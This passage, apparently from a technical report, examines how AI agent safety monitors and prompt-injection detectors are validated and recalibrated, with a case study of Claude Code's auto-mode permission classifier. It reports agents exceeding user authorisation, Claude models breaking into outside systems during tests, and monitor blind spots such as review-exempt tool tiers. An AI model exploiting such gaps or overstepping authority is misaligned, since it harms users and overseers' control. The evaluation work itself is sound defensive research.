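*Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) applied similar weights to the AUC of eight thrombosis models in 12 datasets. The weighted AUCs varied less between datasets, so differences in case mix had caused part of the variation. In simulations, the weighted AUC was unbiased only if the model predicting dataset membership allowed for nonlinear relationships and the datasets' case mix overlapped.

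Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 90 blatant unsafe traces and 10 subtle ones, and a company knows from an audit that its own unsafe traces are 20% blatant and 80% subtle. Each subtle trace then gets a weight of 8 and each blatant one about 0.22. The weighted sensitivity is the correct 51%, but it is only about as precise as an estimate from 16 equally weighted traces, because the 10 subtle traces carry 80% of the weight.

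### Unsafe traces without an attacker

Reweighting cannot supply a kind of case that the collection leaves out. Many agent benchmarks concentrate on attacks, but an agent can also do harm when nobody is trying to mislead it. All the unsafe traces in HINTBench are of this kind, and it includes safe traces for comparison. In one unsafe trace, the user agrees to cancel a meeting, then notices that it is with an external partner and says not to, but the agent cancels it anyway.

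Wang and colleagues divide such mistakes into five categories:

- The agent goes beyond what the user authorised, as in the invoice example.
- It relies on a tool or permission that it doesn't have.
- It states facts without evidence.
- It skips a necessary check.
- It loses track of what has happened, for example by reporting that an email was sent after the mail server failed.

Wang and colleagues built the main set by generating safe traces from 30 scenarios, such as banking and travel booking, and having a language model insert one to three mistakes into some of them. Three people reviewed 1,147 candidates. From the traces that all three accepted, they chose 400 unsafe and 136 safe ones. The reviewers disagreed about 29% of the candidates, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

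They tested six released guards and a range of general-purpose models. They also ran a second test on unfinished traces, in which each unsafe trace stops just after the first risky action. The table shows the share of traces each monitor flagged. ShieldAgent's figures were calculated from its published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Monitor | Unsafe, whole trace | Safe, whole trace | Unsafe, unfinished | Safe, unfinished |
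|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen-7B | 95.8% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| AgentDoG-Llama-8B | 91.5% | 86.0% | 91.3% | 78.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 80.5% | 74.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.5% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 87.5% | 24.3% | 40.3% | 6.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, prompted | 83.0% | 15.4% | 39.8% | 6.8% |

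None of the guards separated unsafe traces from safe ones well. Three flagged most traces of either kind, and three flagged very few. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B had the highest accuracy of the six, at 73.3%, but a monitor that flagged every trace would have scored 74.6%. If one trace in 100 were unsafe, about 1% of AgentDoG-Qwen-7B's alarms would be right, so an alarm would be almost no evidence that a trace was unsafe. For Kimi-K2.5, about 5% of alarms would be right.

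The general-purpose models did much better on whole traces, but the comparison favours them. Their prompt described all five kinds of mistake and told them to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt, while the guards used their own standard prompts. Some guards may have missed a false claim about a rent payment because their definition of "unsafe" doesn't cover it. HINTBench traces also average 24 steps, more than twice as many as ATBench traces. The guards' low scores therefore reflect different rules and longer traces as well as the absence of an attacker.

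The general-purpose models had more trouble with unfinished traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 88% of the unsafe traces when it read them in full, but only 40% when they stopped after the first risky action. Later steps often contain further mistakes or visible consequences.

Some mistakes are also much harder to find than others. In a test that asked models to identify risky steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 located 75% of the steps where the agent exceeded its authority, but only 36% of those with unsupported or false factual claims. If 80% of an agent's mistakes were of the first kind and 20% of the second, the model would locate about 67% of them, compared with about 44% if the proportions were reversed.

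Wang and colleagues also reconstructed 30 unsafe and 30 safe traces from audits of real office agents. ShieldAgent caught 27 of the unsafe traces, and its F1 scores imply that it flagged 10 of the safe ones, a much lower false positive rate than on the synthetic set. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B no longer flagged nearly every trace, but it caught only 17 of the unsafe ones. It caught all six in which the agent had skipped a check and none of the six in which the agent had relied on a tool or permission it lacked. Qwen3Guard-8B and ShieldGemma-9B caught none of the unsafe traces. Sixty traces are too few to rank the guards, but the results differ enough from the synthetic ones that a company shouldn't use either set to predict a guard's false positive rate on its own agents.

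## Adjusting scores and thresholds to a new deployment

A monitor that does badly in a new setting sometimes still scores unsafe traces above safe ones, and only the size of the scores is wrong. In that case, a company can recalibrate the scores with a modest amount of local data instead of replacing the monitor. Recalibration can't help if the scores no longer separate unsafe traces from safe ones, so the company first has to find out which problem its monitor has.

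### Shifting and stretching the scores

The standard correction converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and applies a straight line:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The number a moves every score up or down by the same amount, which corrects a monitor that consistently overstates or understates the danger. In the thrombosis study by Debray and colleagues, the predicted risks in one primary care sample were too high by 0.52 on this scale. Setting a to −0.52 and b to 1 turns a predicted risk of 22% into 14%, close to the actual risk in that sample.

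The number b stretches or compresses the scores. Suppose 90% of the traces that a monitor scores at 0.99 are unsafe, and 10% of the traces it scores at 0.01 are unsafe. The scores have log-odds of 4.6 and −4.6, while the actual rates have log-odds of 2.2 and −2.2, so b should be 0.48 and a should be 0. Riley and colleagues note that a slope (b) below 1, which means the scores are too extreme, is common in external validations and is consistent with overfitting during development.

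To find a and b, a company labels some local traces and fits a logistic regression, with the label as the outcome and the old log-odds as the only input. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, point out that this regression can fit only a straight line. If a monitor's low scores are accurate but its high scores are too high, no single a and b will fit both, and the company needs a flexible curve.

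### Correcting for the base rate

If only the share of unsafe traces has changed, a company can calculate *a* without fitting anything. For example, the injection detector's score of 0.90, calibrated on half-malicious data, means odds of 9 to 1. The starting odds in that data were 1 to 1, so the evidence multiplied them by 9. Where one case in 100 is malicious, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 9 gives 1 to 11, or about 8%.

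In the formula, b is 1 and

a = ln(new odds of unsafe) − ln(old odds of unsafe) = ln(1/99) − ln(1) = −4.6

The same correction gives these results for other scores:

| Original score | Real chance if 1 in 100 is unsafe | Real chance if 1 in 1,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The company needs a fairly accurate estimate of its base rate. If the true rate is one in 300 rather than one in 100, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of about 3%.

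The correction also suits only some monitors. Applying it to the harm predictor described earlier would make correct risk estimates wrong. Barreñada and colleagues show why with a model that predicts whether ovarian tumours are malignant. Across 14 centres, the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%, and the model's average prediction ranged from 10% to 53% because its inputs already reflected many of the differences between patients. The predictions were still too low overall, but a full base-rate correction would have counted those differences twice.

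### What each update needs

| Update | Local data needed | Can it change the order of traces? |
|---|---|---|
| a, from the base rate | An estimate of the share of unsafe traces | No |
| a, fitted to labels | About 100 unsafe traces, plus safe ones | No |
| a and b | About 200 unsafe traces with a wide range of scores, plus safe ones | No |
| A flexible rising curve | More than for a and b | No |
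| Retraining the monitor | From a few dozen examples of a missing kind to many thousands, plus a separate test set | Yes |

The figures of 100 and 200 are a guide based on the rule of thumb for external validation. Riley and colleagues cite 200 for assessing calibration. With 100 unsafe traces, the margin of error on the corrected odds is at least 20% either way.

Simple updates can greatly improve calibration. Riley and colleagues describe a model of death from breast cancer in eight countries. The prediction interval for its calibration slope in a new country ran from 0.41 to 1.58, where 1 is ideal. When researchers re-estimated only the baseline death rate in each country, the interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08. That baseline is a curve of death rates over time, so re-estimating it does more than changing the single number a.

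An update to the overall score can also leave large errors in subgroups. In a British database of 1.1 million women, the Framingham score for heart disease predicted only 3% more cases than occurred, but it overestimated the risk for women aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it for those aged 70 to 74. A monitor could similarly overestimate the risk of file edits and underestimate the risk of payments. One value of a can't fix both errors, so the company would need a separate correction for each type of action, and enough labels to estimate each one.

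None of the first four updates can restore a monitor's lost ability to rank cases. Suppose two traces have log-odds of 2 and 1. With a = −4.6 and b = 0.5, they become −3.6 and −4.1, and the first still scores higher. Every pair keeps its order as long as b is positive, so a monitor with an AUC of 0.60 still has that AUC after recalibration.

Retraining can change how a monitor ranks cases, but only if its inputs contain the necessary information. A monitor that doesn't receive tool outputs can't learn to spot malicious instructions in them, however many labelled traces its developers add. In medicine, Riley and colleagues conclude that a different population may need an entirely new model. Their example is the Cambridge diabetes risk score, which researchers developed in mostly white areas of Britain. It ranks patients less well than a later score developed in a wider range of places.

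### Detectors under new attacks

Two studies from 2026 kept detectors' thresholds fixed while the attacks changed. Both tested prompt injection in single inputs, not whole agent traces.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, as well as a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then applied it to other datasets. The hardest attacks were hijacks, in which an instruction at the end of an email or table tells the model to do something like answer in emoji or in code. The last column shows the results after Biswas chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless emails and tables.

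| Detector | Direct attacks missed | Hijacks missed | Harmless documents flagged | AUC on hijacks | Hijacks missed with new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.42 | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.63 | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.59 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 31.2% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.91 | – |

With the original threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of harmless documents instead of 1% and still missed most hijacks. Harmless documents scored so high that Biswas had to raise the threshold to the maximum to reduce false alarms. Almost no attack reached the new threshold, so the detector missed even more hijacks. Its AUC was 0.42, which means it scored a hijack below a harmless document more often than above it.

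A further experiment suggests why ProtectAI-v2 stopped ranking attacks above harmless inputs. Harmless-sounding injected instructions scored 0.52 on average when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. An instruction surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary text scored 0.007, but with the same amount of meaningless padding it scored 0.600, so the ordinary text lowered the score, not the added length. Recalibration can't restore the classifier's ability to detect the attack in that text.

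The judge had a different problem because its threshold was too high for the new inputs. It still ranked hijacks well above harmless documents, with an AUC of 0.91, but it flagged only one document in 1,000. Biswas concludes that this is purely a calibration failure. Lowering the threshold would catch more hijacks, but the AUC doesn't show how many. It averages over all thresholds, and a company that can tolerate only 1% false alarms can use only a small part of that range. On another set of attacks, which planted scams and misinformation in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an AUC of 0.89 but missed 68% of the attacks even with a new threshold.

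When the three classifiers missed an attack, they usually gave it a score very close to zero, with averages between about 0.001 and 0.007. This is partly because the thresholds were all below 0.03, so any missed attack had to score lower than that. Sending uncertain cases to a person, a popular remedy, would still not catch these attacks, because a reviewer who reads everything scored between 0.3 and 0.7 would see none of them.

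Biswas also argues that the usual measure of calibration hides this danger. On the planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an average calibration error of only 0.06 over all documents, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The error on attacks compares each attack's score with 1, so it is large for any detector that gives attacks low scores, even a calibrated one. About 7% of the documents contained attacks, so a detector that scored every document at 0.07 would be calibrated and still have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. The figure of 0.91 therefore means that the attacks scored 0.09 on average, which is a serious weakness in detection more than in calibration.

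How different the new inputs looked did not predict which detectors would fail. Biswas trained a membership model to separate the original attacks from each new set, and it did so almost perfectly every time, even for jailbreaks, though the classifiers missed only 1% to 14% of those.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained their own detectors. They fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on 694 prompts, chose thresholds on another 149, and then kept them fixed for three outside test sets. The results are averages over three random splits of the original data:

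| Test set | Prompts | RoBERTa macro-F1 | RoBERTa AUC | DeBERTa, attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 149 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 768 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 34% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 678 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 35% |
| Large injection benchmark | 3,986 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 10% |

Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains most of the trouble at strict thresholds, though they say they ran no dedicated calibration study. Their figures count partly against this explanation. They calculated the last column from each test set's full range of thresholds, which means it depends only on how the detector ranks the prompts, so no choice of a and b could change the fall from 74% to 10%.

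The fixed threshold explains some of the drop in macro-F1. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.84 can reach a macro-F1 of about 0.76 on a balanced set. A better threshold might therefore recover about 0.12 of the 0.31 that RoBERTa lost on the large benchmark. The rest of the drop comes from RoBERTa ranking attacks above harmless prompts less reliably.

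The 74% is also less certain than it looks because the test set from the original sources had only 40 harmless prompts. A single false alarm among them gives a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

Both studies found that ProtectAI-v2 did poorly on the set with suspicious but harmless prompts. Akinrele and Gowda, who tested it as part of a commercial-style toolkit, found that it caught none of the set's attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Biswas found that it flagged 46% of the same harmless prompts at the fixed threshold.

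### Judges that only answer yes or no

A prompted judge often returns a single word, which leaves almost nothing to recalibrate. A company can still estimate how likely a trace is to be unsafe after each answer. The earlier example monitor caught 80% of unsafe traces and flagged 1% of safe ones. If one trace in 100 is unsafe, a "yes" from that monitor means a 45% chance that the trace is unsafe, and a "no" means about a 0.2% chance. But every "yes" has the same score, so the company can't raise the threshold to drop the weakest alarms or lower it to catch more unsafe traces.

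The company can get finer scores in several ways. Biswas used the probability the model assigned to "Yes" relative to "No" as its next word, which works only if the model's provider reveals those probabilities. Storf and colleagues asked their judges for a score from 1 to 10. The company can also ask the same question several times and count the answers, at several times the cost. Rewriting the prompt to make the judge stricter is not recalibration, because it can change which traces the judge flags as well as how many.

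### The cost of local labels

Fitting a and b requires unsafe traces from the new setting, which take a long time to find. If one trace in 1,000 is unsafe, finding 100 unsafe traces by random sampling requires reading about 100,000 traces. At three minutes each, that would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

Reading flagged traces is much cheaper, because far more of them are unsafe, but it can't reveal what the monitor missed. The usual compromise is a sample in two parts. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million traces, and reviewers read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged traces, chosen at random within each group:

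1. Of the flagged traces they read, 300 are unsafe. That is 30%, so about 3,000 of all the flagged traces are unsafe.
2. Of the unflagged traces they read, one is unsafe. That is 0.1% of 990,000, so the monitor missed about 990.
3. Estimated sensitivity is 3,000 / (3,000 + 990), or 75%.

The sensitivity estimate depends on a single trace. Finding one unsafe trace in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.003% and 0.56%, or between 25 and 5,500 missed traces, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 99%. One labelling mistake would also change the estimate, to 100% if that trace was actually safe or to 60% if the reviewers overlooked a second unsafe one. The company should have several people check the few unsafe traces in the unflagged group, and as many of the doubtful ones as possible.

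Reading ten times as many unflagged traces would help. If 10 of 10,000 were unsafe, the range would narrow to between 62% and 86%.

A second monitor can direct reviewers to likely misses, but it may leave others unflagged. Suppose it flags 20,000 of the traces that the first monitor passed, and 4% of these are unsafe, which adds 800 known misses. Reviewers still need to sample the other 970,000 traces at random. If they read 1,000 of them and find nothing unsafe, up to 0.3% could still be unsafe, or about 2,900 more misses. Reading traces that scored just below the threshold can also leave misses undetected, since misses like those in Biswas's study score close to zero.

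To fit a and b on such a sample, the company has to weight the traces. In the example, each flagged trace stands for 10 others and each unflagged one for 990. Unsafe traces make up 15% of the sample but about 0.4% of real traffic, so without the weights the recalibrated scores would be far too high.

**Anthropic's search for incidents.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows these problems at a very large scale. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, looking for cases where Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

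Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from red-team work, evaluations, training environments and other sources. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Only four of the 481 million transcripts contained incidents, or about one in 120 million, so reading transcripts at random was unlikely to find them. Even a random 10% sample would have missed all four about two times in three. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

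But the search gives only weak evidence about what it missed. Anthropic does not describe any random check of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag. The search found all four known incidents, but a search that finds only 40% of such cases could also have done so, and the known incidents may have influenced what the search looked for. The result also depends on how severe an action has to be to count. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four milder kinds of action, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

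Human reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some of its automated monitors' flags on training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. Any company that recalibrated its monitor with such labels would lower scores that were correct.

The other problem was missing records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting for internal use turned off the logging of flags as well as the blocking, so anyone looking for dangerous exchanges later had to go back to the raw transcripts. A company that wants to sample traces by score needs to store the score of every trace, including those it does not intend to block.

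### Choosing a threshold by net benefit

Once the scores are calibrated, the company still has to decide how high a risk justifies an alarm. Medical researchers use net benefit, which puts catches and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = unsafe traces flagged − w × safe traces flagged

Here w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the harm of one miss. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, w is 1/50. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of cases, which doesn't affect the choice of threshold.

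The table applies this to the invented monitor from the start, whose sensitivity and false positive rate were 5% and 0% at a threshold of 0.9, 80% and 10% at 0.5, and 98% and 50% at 0.1. It shows the net benefit per 100,000 traces when w is 1/50:

| Policy | 1 in 10 unsafe | 1 in 100 unsafe | 1 in 1,000 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 7,820 | 602 | −120 |
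| Threshold 0.1 | 8,900 | −10 | −901 |
| Flag everything | 8,200 | −980 | −1,898 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best threshold rises as unsafe traces become rarer, even if the monitor and the harms stay the same. When one trace in 1,000 is unsafe, a threshold of 0.5 is worse than having no monitor. Even the 5 in the top row is doubtful. The monitor raised no false alarms on 900 safe traces, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the harm from false alarms would outweigh the benefit of catching unsafe traces.

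With calibrated scores, the company can calculate the best threshold directly. An alarm is worthwhile if the odds that the trace is unsafe are higher than w. For w = 1/50, that is a probability of about 2%. If the scores were calibrated on data that was half unsafe, correcting for the base rate puts the threshold at an original score of 0.66 when one deployment trace in 100 is unsafe, and 0.95 when one in 1,000 is.

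Estimating net benefit also takes fewer labels than estimating sensitivity. In the two-part sample, the monitor flagged about 3,000 unsafe traces and 7,000 safe ones, so its net benefit is about 3,000 − 7,000/50, or 2,860. This calculation doesn't use the number of unsafe traces the monitor missed. To decide whether to lower the threshold, reviewers need to read only the traces that score just below it. If more than 2% of those traces are unsafe, a lower threshold is better.

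Choosing w is the hard part, because people will disagree about how many interrupted tasks are as bad as one leaked password. A company can repeat the calculation for a range of values, such as 1/10 to 1/200. If the same threshold is best for every value, the company can use it without settling the disagreement.

### Drift and changes of agent

A recalibrated monitor can go out of date as users, attacks and tools change, a process called drift. Replacing the agent's model can have the same effect immediately.

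The share of actions a monitor flags can differ greatly between agents. Anthropic ran one of its internal monitors, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter, on transcripts from two of its incidents. The monitor flagged about 50% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only around 1% of Claude Mythos 5's. The incidents also involved different tasks, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as a reason to allow the actions. Anthropic raised the share for Mythos 5 to about 50% by removing the agent's reasoning from the monitor's input.

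A company can use ordinary, unlabeled traffic to compare the distribution of scores before and after a change of agent, and to reset the threshold. If one trace in 1,000 is unsafe, a threshold that flags 1% of all traces has a false positive rate between 0.9% and 1%, and 10,000 traces are enough to set that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The company shouldn't automate the reset, because a monitor that always flags 1% of traces will never show a rise in attacks.

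Other checks need a steady supply of labels. Reading 200 flagged traces a month would reveal a fall in precision from 30% to 15%, but a fall to 25% could easily be chance. If the fall is real, there may be fewer attacks, more missed attacks or more false alarms. Multiplying the number of flags by one minus precision shows whether false alarms have increased. To tell fewer attacks from more misses, the company can stage unsafe actions with the new agent in a test environment and count how many the monitor catches. Unsafe traces saved from the old agent can't replace these tests, because they don't show how the new agent writes or what kinds of mistakes it makes.

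## A deployed monitor examined: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the action gate in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic and several outside teams have tested it on different kinds of action, so its error rates can be compared across workloads. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default. A company can therefore end up relying on it for tools and tasks that none of these tests covered.

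### Which actions reach the classifier

Anthropic's March 2026 post on the design sorts tool calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that only read, such as file search, run without review, as do commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad advance approvals, such as one for all shell commands.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because a person can check them later in version control.
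3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external services.

The classifier is a prompted language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own text so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and leaves out tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

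When Anthropic tried other inputs for the classifier, adding the agent's text and the tool outputs made it less accurate on a set of dangerous actions. It missed the fewest of these actions when it was given only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to lean towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the second stage gives the same model the same input and asks it to reason before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if the second verdict is also to block. The agent then receives the reason and can try a safer route, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. A separate probe scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

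The classifier's prompt has three slots users can fill with their own rules. The first lists what counts as trusted, which by default is only the current code repository. The second lists what to block and has more than 20 default rules, such as one against pushing code straight to the main branch. The third lists exceptions.

Anthropic's configuration guide now divides the block rules into hard and soft ones, and exceptions can override only the soft ones. Developers can add to their company's central rules but not remove them. The classifier ignores rules stored in the project, since a malicious repository could otherwise supply its own.

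*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Some teams there have loosened or tightened the classifier for their own work.

### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The last column is the 95% range that follows from the number of cases.

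| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages | Range for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

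In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it found. The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but nearly triples the number of overeager actions the monitor misses.

The 17% corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the range comes from the Wilson formula:

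(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of 9% to 30%, so a company that planned for a miss rate of one in six might face a rate as low as one in eleven or as high as about one in three. The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Averaging would reduce random variation in the classifier's verdicts on those 52 actions, but it wouldn't make the actions more representative.

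The range accounts only for random variation, and how Anthropic found the 52 cases matters at least as much. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Suppose Claude attempted 200 such actions and people noticed 52. If the classifier missed 17% of the noticed actions and 50% of the rest, its miss rate across all 200 would be (9 + 74) / 200, or about 42%.

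The classifier's miss rate on actions that users did not notice is unknown, but it is probably higher than 17%, because the actions people tend to notice, such as deletions and overwritten histories, are also the ones the classifier's rules name.

Anthropic also used the 52 cases during development to tune the first stage and compare different inputs, so the result is not a clean held-out test. The 10,000 tool calls all came from Anthropic's own staff, so they are evidence about only one setting.

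### Consent errors

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the branch's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

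These errors matter for transfer because they depend on how people phrase requests. They are more likely when a team writes "tidy up the repo" than when it writes "delete my three merged local branches".

*Ajar* (2026) shows how strongly the user's words affect auto mode's verdicts. To get verdicts on particular tool calls, its testers had to instruct the agent to propose those calls. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. They got usable verdicts only after moving the instruction to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the agent.

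### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, designed a test of this weakness. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, 32 for each of four tasks: cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, deleting old files from cloud storage, deleting old code branches and restarting services. The requests ranged from naming one exact target to describing a loose group, such as old jobs in a range of ticket numbers. For each request, a fixed answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to change.

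Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers with auto mode on. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them unsafe and 111 safe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%. The 95% range is 74% to 87%, adjusted for the similarity of actions from the same request.

The paper's counts make it possible to separate two kinds of miss:

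| Task | Unsafe actions | Blocked | Judged and allowed | Never sent to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 6 | 29 | 49 |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| Restarting services | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **142** | **27** | **64** | **51** |

Of the 115 misses, 51 (44%) were actions that auto mode allows without review. The agent used whichever tool was at hand, including tools in a tier exempt from review, and wasn't trying to avoid the classifier.

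A monitor's overall sensitivity is the product of its coverage and its accuracy on what it covers:

share of unsafe actions blocked = share that reach the classifier × share of those that it blocks

Only 64% of the unsafe actions reached the classifier, and it blocked 30% of those, or 19% of the total. Even a perfect classifier would have missed the other 36%. Sending every action to the existing classifier would have raised the total blocked only to 30%, assuming it blocked the extra unsafe actions at the same rate.

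The monitor's coverage depends on the deployment setting. Reviewing edits afterwards works well for source code, but less well for files that control a live system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a later version of Claude Code and found that the exemption for edits still applied, so a company has to work out which of its agent's actions skip review.

In the other 64 misses, the classifier judged an unsafe action and allowed it. Of the 160 actions it judged, it blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe. Some of the false alarms were repeats, because the agent often retried a blocked command.

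Auto mode blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it was no better at distinguishing unsafe actions from safe ones. Over all 253 actions, it blocked 12% of the unsafe actions and 9% of the safe ones in low-impact environments. In high-impact environments, such as production systems, it blocked 25% of the unsafe actions and 35% of the safe ones. Lowering the threshold for blocking would have much the same effect.

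The labels contain some errors. A language model applied the answer key to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues show that reversing the six disputed labels barely changes the miss rate, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would mean about 30 disputed labels. None of the six involved an action on a forbidden target, so the count of misses is probably more reliable than the count of false alarms.

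### Whether the two results conflict

Ji and colleagues are largely right that their results and Anthropic's reflect different workloads and don't contradict each other. They chose requests where the permitted and forbidden targets look alike, and harder cases lower the same monitor's sensitivity. Their 70.3% is the figure to compare with Anthropic's 17%, because both describe the classifier's own verdicts. Chance can't explain the gap, since the uncertainty range around 17% ends at about 30%.

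But the stress test's workload is within auto mode's intended use. Anthropic's post gives examples of actions that auto mode should block. In one, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes remote branches by pattern. In another, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. Two of the four tasks in the stress test are close copies of these. The classifier allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe branch deletions, and 15 of the 30 unsafe job cancellations that it judged.

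Because error rates depend on the workload, the 17% miss rate also can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. If half of a company's unsafe actions resembled the stress test and half resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, the classifier would miss about 44%. The false positive rate is even more sensitive to the workload. If just 5% of the safe actions the classifier judged resembled those in the stress test, its false positive rate would be about 2%, five times Anthropic's figure.

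### What happens when the request states the rules

A later study suggests that much of the problem lies in the requests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached each product's classifier. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), though with so few cases the difference from the earlier 70% could be chance. It also blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%). Codex's classifier missed 93% of out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code's missed 80%.

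The classifier's verdicts were inconsistent. When the researchers sent the same 24 actions to Claude Code's classifier twice more, it missed 10 on the first rerun and 16 on the second.

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in earlier tool outputs. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files when the request didn't mention that limit. Without the rule, an authorised deletion and a forbidden one can look the same to a monitor, which can then only block more or fewer of both. That would explain why the classifier blocked safe and unsafe actions at similar rates in both studies.

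Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 to 2 out of 24, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%.

The added sentence helped the agent even more. When Claude Code repeated all 128 tasks with that sentence, it proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks ending in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

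A real company wouldn't do quite this well. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. They were also in the request rather than in auto mode's rule slots, and nobody has published a test of how well the classifier follows a company's own standing rules.

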